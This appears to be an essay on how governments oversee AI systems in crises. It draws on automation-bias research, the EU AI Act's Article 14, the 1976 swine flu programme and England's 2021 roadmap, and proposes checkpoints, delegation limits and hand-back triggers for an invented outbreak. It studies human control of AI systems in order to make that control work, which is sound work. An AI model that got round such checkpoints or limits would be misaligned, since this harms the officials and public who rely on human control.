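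Experience helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but even experienced reviewers miss many of them. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category in 80% of cases when the suggestion was right, but in only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

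In an experiment published in 2025, Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI advice, with a time limit on some of the estimates. The advice improved performance overall. But automation bias, in which experts dropped an initially correct estimate because of wrong advice, occurred at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though the study had too few participants to rule out a modest effect. It did seem to make the resulting errors worse.

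The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came mainly in decision tasks and where the AI alone was better than the person. Where the person was better, the combination tended to beat both. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no clear difference.

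Simple arithmetic shows why a good system can get worse when somebody supervises it. For a yes-or-no decision, let *a* be the share of cases in which the system is right, *c* the share of its mistakes that the supervisor corrects, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the supervisor wrongly overrules. Together they are right in a share of cases equal to

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c.

Suppose the system is right a fraction a of the time, and its supervisor catches a fraction c of its mistakes and overrules a fraction f of its good advice. The supervisor improves on the system only if (1 − a)c is greater than af. If the system is right 90% of the time, c has to be more than nine times f, so a supervisor who overrules 5% of good advice has to catch more than 45% of the mistakes. If the system is right 98% of the time, c has to be more than 49 times f, so a supervisor who overrules more than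 about 2% of good advice makes the results worse even if they catch every mistake.

However, this treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the system recommends culling herds, and wrongly killing a herd does 20 times as much harm as wrongly sparing one for a day. If 98% of its recommendations are right, a supervisor who wrongly spares 5% of the herds that should die still prevents more harm than they cause if they stop more than about 12% of the mistaken culls. Human approval is therefore easiest to justify where wrongly taking an action does much more harm than wrongly refusing it.

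Officials can estimate c and f by planting mistakes in an exercise, but they need to plant many. A supervisor who catches all of 20 planted mistakes could still be missing up to 14% of mistakes in the long run, at the 95% confidence level. SAPEA also describes ways to reduce overreliance, such as prompts that make people reconsider the AI's output and systems that return uncertain cases to a person. An exercise can show whether these work for a particular team.

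Most of this research involves many small decisions with known answers, so it applies well to an official approving deliveries but less well to a cabinet deciding on a lockdown. Ministers make few such decisions, and even years later people disagree about which were right.

### When approval makes a bad system acceptable

Ben Green argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that oversight rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies and compared what they expected of people with the evidence on what people can do. When a system is too unreliable or too controversial to act alone, he argued, the government answers objections by requiring a person to approve the system's decisions. Since people are poor at catching a system's mistakes, the danger remains, but the rule makes it easier for the government to adopt a system it should have rejected.

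The person who approves a decision may also take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses to protect the people inside. At Stanford, the managers instead shifted the blame to the formula used to allocate vaccines. In both cases, the people who set up the arrangement can escape attention.

Even a weak check can stop a gross error, and removing Stanford's approval step would not have improved its formula. These are good reasons to keep a person who can stop the system, but they don't show that the system was fit to use.

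Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to show that using an algorithm was appropriate at all, and that people could oversee it in the way the agency proposed. The public could then review the plan before the agency adopted it. An agency can't do all this in the second week of an epidemic, so it would have to do most of it beforehand, or limit an untested system to giving advice.

To apply the argument, officials can ask whether they would let the system run for a day without the person who approves its actions. If they would, approval is an extra precaution. If not, safety depends on that person, and officials need evidence that the person catches mistakes.

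### Who answers for the decision

The 2009 L'Aquila earthquake in Italy shows what can happen when nobody separates advice from decisions. That March, after months of tremors, experts met in L'Aquila to assess the risk. An official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, gave a reassuring television interview. Six days later, the earthquake killed 309 people. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter. In 2014 an appeals court overturned the scientists' convictions but upheld De Bernardinis's, with a shorter sentence.

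SAPEA cites the trial as a warning about the legal risk of confusing an uncertain forecast with a rule for action. It recommends that governments settle thresholds and priorities before a crisis and keep them independent of the tool, whether that is AI, a statistical model or expert judgement. Scientists would then be accountable for the quality of a forecast, and politicians for what they had decided to do at each level of risk.

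The same principle applies within an AI system's chain of approval. If an order sent vaccines to the wrong town, the manager who set the workload can fairly be held responsible, but not the official who had 2.4 minutes to review each order. A developer should answer for defects it knew about and did not disclose, and a minister for the system's objective and how much the system may do without approval.

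When responsibility is divided in this way, each person may blame another. One minister should therefore answer for the whole arrangement, including the choice of people to supervise it. Records would also help if they show what the approving official saw, how long the official had to decide and whether anybody offered an alternative. A log with only a name and a time could make a rushed approval look like a considered decision.

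### The European academies' review

SAPEA wrote its review in under six months for the European Commission's Emergency Response Coordination Centre. It found AI most useful for standardised, data-rich tasks in frequent disasters such as floods, wildfires and droughts. AI systems can watch sensors continuously, improve early warnings, estimate damage from satellite images and sort social media posts. They do worse in unfamiliar places and new kinds of crisis, where they lack suitable training data. By that standard, AI would have been least reliable in early 2020, when governments most needed help.

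The review's most encouraging example of people and AI working together is ORCHID, a project that supported a relief organisation after the 2015 earthquake in Nepal. Responders had the system draft plans when time was short, then used it to watch for signs that a plan's assumptions no longer held. This gave them time to consider more options. SAPEA credits the deployment with helping to save lives, but reports no comparison with relief work done without it. Nick Jennings, one of the review's authors, had also led the project. The responders had to change how they worked to suit the system.

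SAPEA firmly holds that people should decide moral trade-offs. It argues that many of the values involved are too abstract to formalise, that an AI system cannot take part in democratic deliberation, and that its mandate to make these choices is questionable. The mandate argument is the strongest because it would still hold if a future system could reason about values better than ministers do.

Analysis is harder to separate from moral choice than this suggests. SAPEA lists resource allocation among AI's promising uses, but a program that sends relief to one village before another is ranking people's needs. SAPEA's advice to set priorities in advance partly solves this problem. A government can decide that dialysis patients come before people without mains water, and a system can then work out which lorry goes where. The problem remains for cases nobody anticipated.

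SAPEA also says there appears to be "no evidence as yet on adequate control levels" for different uses of AI in crisis management. Researchers have studied control for weapons, automated vehicles and health care, but nobody knows whether a person should approve each evacuation order or only supervise a system that issues them. SAPEA notes that crisis tools don't consistently have a person in the loop, and that developers don't consistently test the arrangement under stress. The review can therefore support keeping people in charge as a principle, but it doesn't establish how many people a government needs or what they should check.

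In the same month, the EU's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors published a six-page statement, *Framing the risks and opportunities of AI uses in crisis management* (Ellemers, Izdebski and colleagues, 2025). According to Academia Europaea's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management*, the advisors want a formal assessment of the risks, covering cybersecurity, resilience and Europe's dependence on outside suppliers. They want the assessment to compare AI tools with other ways of doing the same job. They also want an inventory of AI tools, particularly those already in use.

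PreventionWeb's *Artificial intelligence in emergency and crisis management* lists these among six recommendations issued with the review. The others are to consider what else the money and effort could achieve, to follow the advisors' 2022 opinion on crisis management, to keep people at the centre of decisions, and to train staff on both AI and non-AI tools. Training on non-AI tools matters because a dispatcher who has forgotten how to work without the system can't realistically refuse its advice.

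### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by risk and places its strictest duties on those it classes as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or ambulances, set dispatch priorities, or triage emergency patients. The Act permits such systems under conditions, according to the European Emergency Number Association's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*.

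The list does not include general early warning or epidemic forecasting, so an AI system that advises a minister to close every school in the country would seem to fall outside it, while one that decides which ambulance goes first is high-risk. A separate entry covers systems that public authorities use to assess the health risk from people entering a country, so a successor to Eva at the Greek border could well qualify. Systems that decide who is eligible for essential public services may qualify too. Military and national security uses are exempt, which could matter if a government treated an outbreak as a suspected biological attack.

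SAPEA is not quite consistent about what makes a system high-risk. It says the label depends on the system's intended use, but it also gives an example in which a company that analyses flood damage has to meet the high-risk requirements, and it doesn't identify a listed use that applies.

Its account of human oversight contains a more important mistake. SAPEA claims that Article 14 explicitly prohibits high-risk systems with a human out of the loop, and so rules out fully autonomous decisions. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, contains no such prohibition. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people assigned to this must, "as appropriate and proportionate", be able to:

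- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor how it is working;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

None of this requires a person to approve each action. The article requires developers to match the oversight to the system's "level of autonomy", which implies that the law allows some autonomy. The law requires people to confirm results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though policing and border control may be exempt.

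A system could therefore send ambulances by itself while a trained supervisor watched and could step in, which is the "act unless stopped" level. A system that nobody monitored or could stop would be very hard to reconcile with the article. SAPEA is right about that extreme case, but the article allows much more automatic action than the review suggests.

Other laws may be stricter. With some exceptions, EU data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Under regulators' guidance, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision.

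Article 14 covers some of the six conditions well, especially understanding and the power to refuse. It does not mention how much time the supervisor needs or require evidence from another source. It covers the alternative only indirectly, through the "safe state". In a dispatch system, ambulances must keep moving even in a safe state, so somebody has to be ready to send them by hand. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

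The Effective Altruism Forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* argues that more accurate systems are harder to supervise, because people trust them more and so notice fewer failures. It also claims that Article 14 does not acknowledge such problems. The current text of Article 14 does name automation bias, but overseers can be aware of the bias and still not resist it.

Supervisors may catch a smaller share of a system's mistakes as they come to trust it. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and its supervisor catches 60, leaving 40. A better system makes only 20, but the supervisor trusts it and catches two, leaving 18. The better system is still safer, but almost all of that safety now comes from the system itself, so a regulator who relied on the supervisor would be badly mistaken about what was protecting the public.

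The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for the listed emergency uses, but the EU postponed them that July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national supervision arrangements. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*. The Act exempts high-risk systems already in service by those dates unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A public ambulance service that installs an automatic dispatch system in December 2026, and doesn't significantly change it, could therefore run it for more than three and a half years before it must meet the requirement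 for effective human oversight.

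## Where to place human checkpoints

The EU's AI Act requires that people can oversee and stop a high-risk system, but it does not specify when anyone must make a decision. A checkpoint is a point, set in advance, at which a named person must decide whether an action starts, continues or stops. The American swine flu programme of 1976 had reviews but no real checkpoints, and it continued for months after the threat had faded.

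### Making a vaccine and using it

In January 1976, respiratory disease spread quickly among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Laboratories found mostly that winter's usual influenza strain, but five samples contained a swine virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports 13 patients, one of whom died, and an estimated 230 infected recruits. The virus could therefore pass between people. But the last known patient entered hospital on 9 February, and nobody isolated the virus outside the base, although health officials searched the surrounding area until 19 March.

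CDC's immunisation advisers met on 10 March. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who later studied the programme for the US health secretary, describe the meeting in *Sencer Decides*, a chapter of their book *The Swine Flu Affair*. Most of the advisers seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2% to 20%, but they did not tell one another. They agreed that companies should make a vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

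David Sencer, CDC's director, asked in a memorandum for a single "go or no go" decision within two weeks on a plan to vaccinate 213 million people. Manufacturing did need a quick decision. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) explains that companies grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and would normally have slaughtered the roosters at that time of year, stopping production for several months. But vaccination could not begin before the summer, so President Gerald Ford could have decided on that part later. Instead, he announced the whole programme the same month.

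By late July, six months had passed without a new case anywhere in the world, and insurers were refusing to cover the vaccine manufacturers. Then an unexplained pneumonia, later named Legionnaires' disease, killed people who had attended a convention in Philadelphia. Laboratories ruled out swine flu by 5 August, but Congress was frightened enough to make the government liable for claims, and the programme continued. Ford's advisers were still telling him, as they had in March, that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, so he had no obvious reason to change his mind.

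Vaccination began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by 16 December. In November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis, and more reports followed. Officials could not yet state the risk on a consent form, so they suspended the programme. CDC's advisers later put the risk of the syndrome at about 1 in 105,000, which was 11 times the risk without vaccination, and the risk of death at 1 in 2 million. Among 40 million people, that comes to about 380 cases and 20 deaths.

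### What evidence would have changed the plan

In *Reflections*, their chapter of lessons, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that officials should have separated the decision to order the vaccine from the decision to use it. They could have ordered it before the egg deadline and made its use depend on a trigger clear to everyone, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They should also have written down their assumptions and answered a broader version of Alexander's question by stating what evidence would make them change course, and what they would do instead. Congress's auditors had already recommended formal reviews at key points. Neustadt and Fineberg agreed, but thought reviewers would achieve little without stated assumptions to check.

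The main objection is that influenza might spread faster than anyone could vaccinate. Sencer's staff had rejected stockpiling because immunity takes two weeks to develop, long enough for the virus to spread through a city and be carried elsewhere by air. Edwin Kilbourne, a virologist who advised the government, still defended immediate vaccination decades later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. But leading sceptics of the programme told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months of the virus reappearing.

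A rough calculation shows what this disagreement was worth. Let p be the chance of a pandemic, S the deaths that vaccinating everybody would cause, and D the extra deaths if officials waited for a second outbreak and a pandemic came. Everybody gets the vaccine in a pandemic under either plan, so waiting costs D lives if there is a pandemic and saves S if there isn't. Vaccinating immediately saves more lives when

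p × D > (1 − p) × S.

At a risk of 1 in 2 million, vaccinating 213 million people would cause about 107 deaths. If p is 20%, immediate vaccination is better when waiting would lead to more than about 430 deaths. If p is 2%, the threshold is about 5,200. A severe pandemic could easily have killed that many people during a delay, so Sencer's plan was defensible in March on deaths alone. But if p had fallen to 0.1% by October, after eight months without an outbreak, immediate vaccination would have been better only if waiting would lead to more than 106,000 deaths. The calculation leaves out paralysis, money and damage to CDC's reputation, all of which favour waiting. It also uses a risk that nobody knew in March. Still, the better choice could change during the year, and the programme had no date on which someone had to redo the calculation.

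Sencer and Millar argue that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake. But they concede that the decision to begin vaccinating because of the Fort Dix outbreak deserves serious debate, and that a programme is harder to change or stop once it becomes a presidential initiative.

The next health secretary, Joseph Califano, faced a narrower choice in early 1977. The usual winter strain had broken out in a Florida nursing home, but the suspension also blocked the vaccine against that strain, because manufacturers had combined it with the swine flu vaccine. Califano asked a broader group of experts, who met for a day in front of reporters and the public. They recommended releasing the combined vaccine for people at high risk and keeping the swine-flu-only vaccine suspended. He accepted this the next day, so separating the two decisions had taken very little time.

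### England's roadmap of 2021

England's plan for leaving its third lockdown separated the decisions from the start. The UK Government's *COVID-19 Response* (2021) set out four steps, with at least five weeks between them. Four weeks were for collecting and analysing data on the previous step, and the fifth gave people notice of the next. Before each step, ministers had to judge whether:

- the vaccination programme was still going well;
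- vaccines were reducing hospital admissions and deaths sufficiently;
- infections risked a surge that would put unsustainable pressure on the NHS;
- new variants had fundamentally changed the risks.

Modellers had recommended that the government follow data rather than dates, because nobody could know in advance how well the vaccines would work or how people would behave. According to *Chapter 5*, they also calculated a range of outcomes before each step, so officials could later see which one the country was following. Ford's advisers had lacked anything similar to compare with events.

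The plan's tests for moving to the next step contained no numbers, so what counted as "unsustainable pressure" was a matter of judgement. Step 1 had two parts, on 8 and 29 March, and the government counted the five weeks from the earlier date. This left only two weeks to observe the effects of ending the stay-at-home rule before step 2 on 12 April. The plan also had no tests for bringing national restrictions back.

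The first three steps happened on the earliest possible dates. Then the Delta variant spread, and ministers decided that the test on variants had not been met. On 14 June they postponed step 4 by up to four weeks and shortened the wait for second doses for people over 40 (Prime Minister's Office, *Vaccination programme accelerated as Step 4 is paused*, 2021). By 10 July health services had given another 7 million doses, the Cabinet Office reported. Step 4 went ahead on 19 July even though cases were rising rapidly. The tests allowed this because they concerned pressure on hospitals rather than the number of cases.

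Sonabend, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Non-pharmaceutical interventions, vaccination, and the SARS-CoV-2 delta variant in England*, estimated that reopening on 21 June might have led to a peak of 3,900 hospital admissions a day (interval 1,500 to 5,700), compared with 1,400 (700 to 1,700) after the delay. The intervals overlap, and the higher figure can't be checked against events because reopening was delayed. A separate model, in *Statistical and agent-based modelling of the transmissibility of different SARS-CoV-2 variants*, also indicated that a month's delay would substantially dampen the wave without preventing growth, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

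Keeling and colleagues describe how, in England, modellers used data from a Monday or Tuesday, two committees discussed the results that week, ministers announced their decision the following Monday, and the rules changed a week later. By then, the data were almost two weeks old. This delay was tolerable because restrictions stayed in place while people deliberated.

### Reviews and expiry dates in law

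England's first lockdown regulations took effect on 26 March 2020. Parliament was not sitting, so ministers used an emergency power in the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, as the legal blogger obiterj (2025) recalls. MPs did not debate the regulations until 4 May, more than five weeks later.

The regulations had two checkpoints. The health secretary had to review the need for the restrictions at least every 21 days and end any that were no longer necessary, and the regulations expired after six months. The first review was due by 16 April, when Dominic Raab, standing in for Johnson, extended the lockdown for at least three weeks and announced five tests for easing it. Three weeks was long enough for the restrictions to show some effect on hospital admissions, but not much on deaths.

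The reviews made ministers return to the question regularly, and the first easing came within a week of the second review. But the regulations did not require the health secretary to publish the evidence or the reasoning, so outsiders could not tell a thorough review from a quick extension. In June the government lengthened the interval to 28 days.

A separate law, the Coronavirus Act, gave ministers other emergency powers for two years. The House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep its temporary provisions, but MPs had to accept or reject them all together. Rejecting them would not have ended a lockdown, because the lockdown rules depended on the 1984 Act. William Wragg, who chaired a Commons committee that examined the law, complained that Parliament had passed it in three sitting days and never had the substantive debate it was promised, according to Local Government Lawyer's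 *Parliament was not given enough of a say on Coronavirus Act*. The government had based the Act on a draft pandemic flu bill that it never published. *MPs say parliament was not given enough of a say on Covid* reports that the committee wanted Parliament to examine draft emergency laws before anyone needs them.

An expiry date forces somebody to act, but it doesn't give them new evidence or a better option. The roadmap's delay because of the Delta variant is the clearest case here of a scheduled review changing a decision. Ministers had a stated test, new data to judge it by, and an easy alternative, which was to stay at step 3.

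### Sorting actions by what a mistake would do

Nobody has tested a full set of checkpoints for AI in an outbreak. *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making* (Campbell, 2026) proposes that systems advising elected officials be able to flag outputs for expert review at key decision points, but an agency still has to choose those points.

To decide where people should check an AI system's actions, an agency can ask whether each action can be undone, whether it restricts anyone's rights, how much harm would result from waiting for a proper check, and how soon a mistake would show up. A reasonable rule is that the first two answers set the highest level of delegation allowed, and that level drops if mistakes would be slow to appear. A shortage of time can raise it by one level, but only if the action restricts nobody or the legislature has approved it in advance. For example,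 a chemical leak may leave only minutes to warn people, so an agency could approve the wording beforehand and let a system send the warning unless the duty officer cancels it.

| Kind of action | Highest level in an outbreak | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the situation and changes nothing else | Inform, without approval | Flagging a cluster | Health agencies already use such systems |
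| Easy to undo, restricts nobody, results within days | Act alone, within a limit | Moving test kits | Evidence from Eva, which allocated tests at the Greek border; the limit is a proposal |
| Hard to take back, restricts nobody | Act after approval | Sending a public alert | Proposal |
| Disrupts many lives, partly reversible, results take weeks | Recommend | Closing schools | Evidence that feedback is slow; the level is a proposal |
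| Takes away liberty or destroys something permanently | Recommend, with no technical means of acting | Confining a district; culling healthy herds | Evidence of harm from the 2001 cull; the level is a proposal |

Slow feedback lets mistakes accumulate. If a system takes n actions a day and mistakes take d days to show up, up to n × d actions can be wrong before anyone knows. At 40 actions a day, that is 80 actions if mistakes take two days to show up and 840 if they take three weeks. If 5% of actions are wrong at random, the expected number of mistakes is four in the first case and 42 in the second. But a faulty data feed could make every action wrong, so officials should base the limit on n × d.

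### Limits, exits and handing back control

A permission to act should cover a listed action, a maximum quantity, an area and a period. When the period ends, the system should go back to only recommending actions until a named person renews the permission. This is a proposal, and the record of the 21-day reviews suggests that it will achieve little unless that person has to compare new data with what the agency expected.

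Restrictions on the public need an end date too, but letting them lapse while ministers argue can be dangerous, as it was in Northern Ireland in autumn 2020. The review should therefore come several days before the restrictions expire, but late enough for the data to show their effect.

A trigger needs conditions for starting and stopping, as Germany's emergency brake had, and also a condition for abandoning it altogether. The roadmap's test on variants is a good model, because it made ministers ask whether their earlier assessment still applied. Germany needed to ask the same about its threshold once many people had been vaccinated.

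Some events should return control to people before a permission expires. These include missing data, disagreement between two sources, reaching a spending limit, a proposed action that isn't on the list, and repeated forecasting errors in the same direction. Five such errors in a row would be a reasonable point to call somebody, since that would happen only about 6% of the time if each day's forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low and the errors were independent. People should also take back control when a new disease appears, because a model trained on past influenza seasons may perform badly in a new pandemic, as Campbell points out. These thresholds are proposals that an agency would have to test.

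The record of each decision should include the assumptions behind it and the evidence that would reverse it, written before the outcome is known. Responders should also have a way to carry on without the AI system. For test kits, this could be as simple as a printed list that allocates them by population, with enough staff on call to use it.

The 1976 swine flu vaccination programme offers some support for rehearsals. A senior health official told Neustadt and Fineberg that a day spent discussing what could go wrong would have caught many of the programme's problems. That October, for example, three elderly people died soon after receiving the vaccine at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. Investigators found no link to the vaccine. CDC then explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die each day, a figure it could have given the states beforehand.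 An agency rehearsing with an AI system could feed it false data, disconnect it without warning, and let a permission expire at 3 a.m. to check who responds.

### Five actions in an invented outbreak

Suppose a new respiratory virus reaches a city of 600,000 people divided into 12 districts. Infections double every four days, and test results take two days.

Each district normally has about two patients with unexplained pneumonia in any four-day period. The AI system alerts the duty epidemiologist whenever it finds six or more. If patients arrive independently, chance alone will produce about 18 such alerts a year across the city. A threshold of nine would reduce this to about one every four years, but an outbreak would have to grow from four extra patients to seven before the system sent an alert, which takes about three days. An unnecessary alert takes a few phone calls to check, so six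 is the better threshold. On Monday the system finds seven patients in the harbour district and sends an alert without approval. The epidemiologist has four hours to investigate or record a reason for dismissing it. If they do neither, the alert goes to a deputy.

On Tuesday the system starts moving test kits. For one week it may redistribute up to 2,000 kits a day from the city's reserve of 20,000, so at most 4,000 can go to the wrong place before the first results come back. It sends most of them to the harbour district, but must use a tenth for random testing in the other 11 districts. A logistics manager looks at the totals each evening. If results stop arriving for a day, the city uses the printed list instead.

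By Thursday, tests have confirmed the outbreak, and the system drafts a text message asking harbour residents with symptoms to get tested. The city's health director must approve it, so she phones the laboratory to confirm the result, then checks that the message has the right area and helpline number. Her checks take half an hour, during which infections grow by about 0.4%. She also approves a correction to send if the message turns out to be wrong, because human approval alone is a poor safeguard. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false missile alert, and the agency took 38 minutes to correct it.

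The same day, the director asks schools to prepare for closure, including care for health workers' children and meals for pupils who depend on them. This is a separate decision from closing the schools, and she can easily cancel the preparations. On Saturday the system recommends a three-week closure, estimates its effect on infections and lists alternatives, such as closing only the harbour schools. The responsible minister has 24 hours to decide, and closes all the city's schools from Monday. She writes down what would make her reopen them early, such as evidence that children rarely pass on the virus. The review is on day 18. Test results typically reflect infections from about a week earlier, so she will have roughly 11 days of useful data.

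The next Wednesday, the system recommends confining the harbour district's 50,000 residents. It cannot issue the order or release the money to enforce it. The minister asks what share of infections is already outside the district, and the estimate from random tests is 40%. Even if confinement stopped every harbour resident from infecting anyone elsewhere, the infections already outside would grow to the current total in 1.3 doublings, or about five days. If only 5% had been outside, that would have taken about 17 days. She refuses, pays people with symptoms to stay at home, and records that she would reconsider if the tests proved badly wrong. If she had agreed, the order would have needed a legal basis, an end date, a quick route to court, and food and medicine for the people inside.

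### Would the checkpoints become rubber stamps?

Officials could approve everything at these checkpoints without thinking. Reviews of the US swine flu programme in June and July 1976 left the plan to vaccinate everybody intact, and British MPs renewed the Coronavirus Act's powers every time. Even under England's roadmap out of lockdown, three of the four steps went ahead on the earliest possible date. Careful reviewers would have made the same decisions if the news was good, so these approvals don't show how carefully anyone checked.

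The scheme reduces the danger by asking people to make fewer decisions. In the invented outbreak, the director and the minister make four substantial decisions in ten days, and nobody has to approve each delivery of test kits. Each of the four decisions comes with a question whose answer could change the outcome.

A human checkpoint makes real scrutiny possible but doesn't guarantee it. Agencies can test for it by putting a serious error into a rehearsal, such as a school closure based on last month's data. If the person at the checkpoint misses the error, they need more time, better information or a different role. If several people miss it, the checkpoint isn't working, and the agency should lower the system's delegation level.

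### Would they cost lives?

Checkpoints take time, and the harm from waiting depends on what happens in the meantime. During the roadmap, waiting kept restrictions in place, which harmed people but held infections down. In the invented outbreak, infections grew by 19% during the minister's 24 hours. A decision to relax a measure can therefore wait for data, but a decision to tighten one needs a deadline. The preparations in schools also help, because the closure can start as soon as the minister agrees. If she doesn't answer in time, the decision should pass to a named deputy rather than to the software.

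Someone who shares Kilbourne's view of 1976 will still object, because if a trigger waits for a second outbreak and that outbreak spreads faster than people can be vaccinated, some will die. Officials can reduce those deaths by making and distributing the vaccine beforehand, but they can't prevent them all. They can also estimate D and p, publish the estimates, and set a date to revise them. If D is large and the action does little harm when the alarm is false, they should approve the action in advance and accept some false alarms. They shouldn't approve confining a district in advance, however fast the virus spreads, because a false alarm would confine 50,000 people needlessly.
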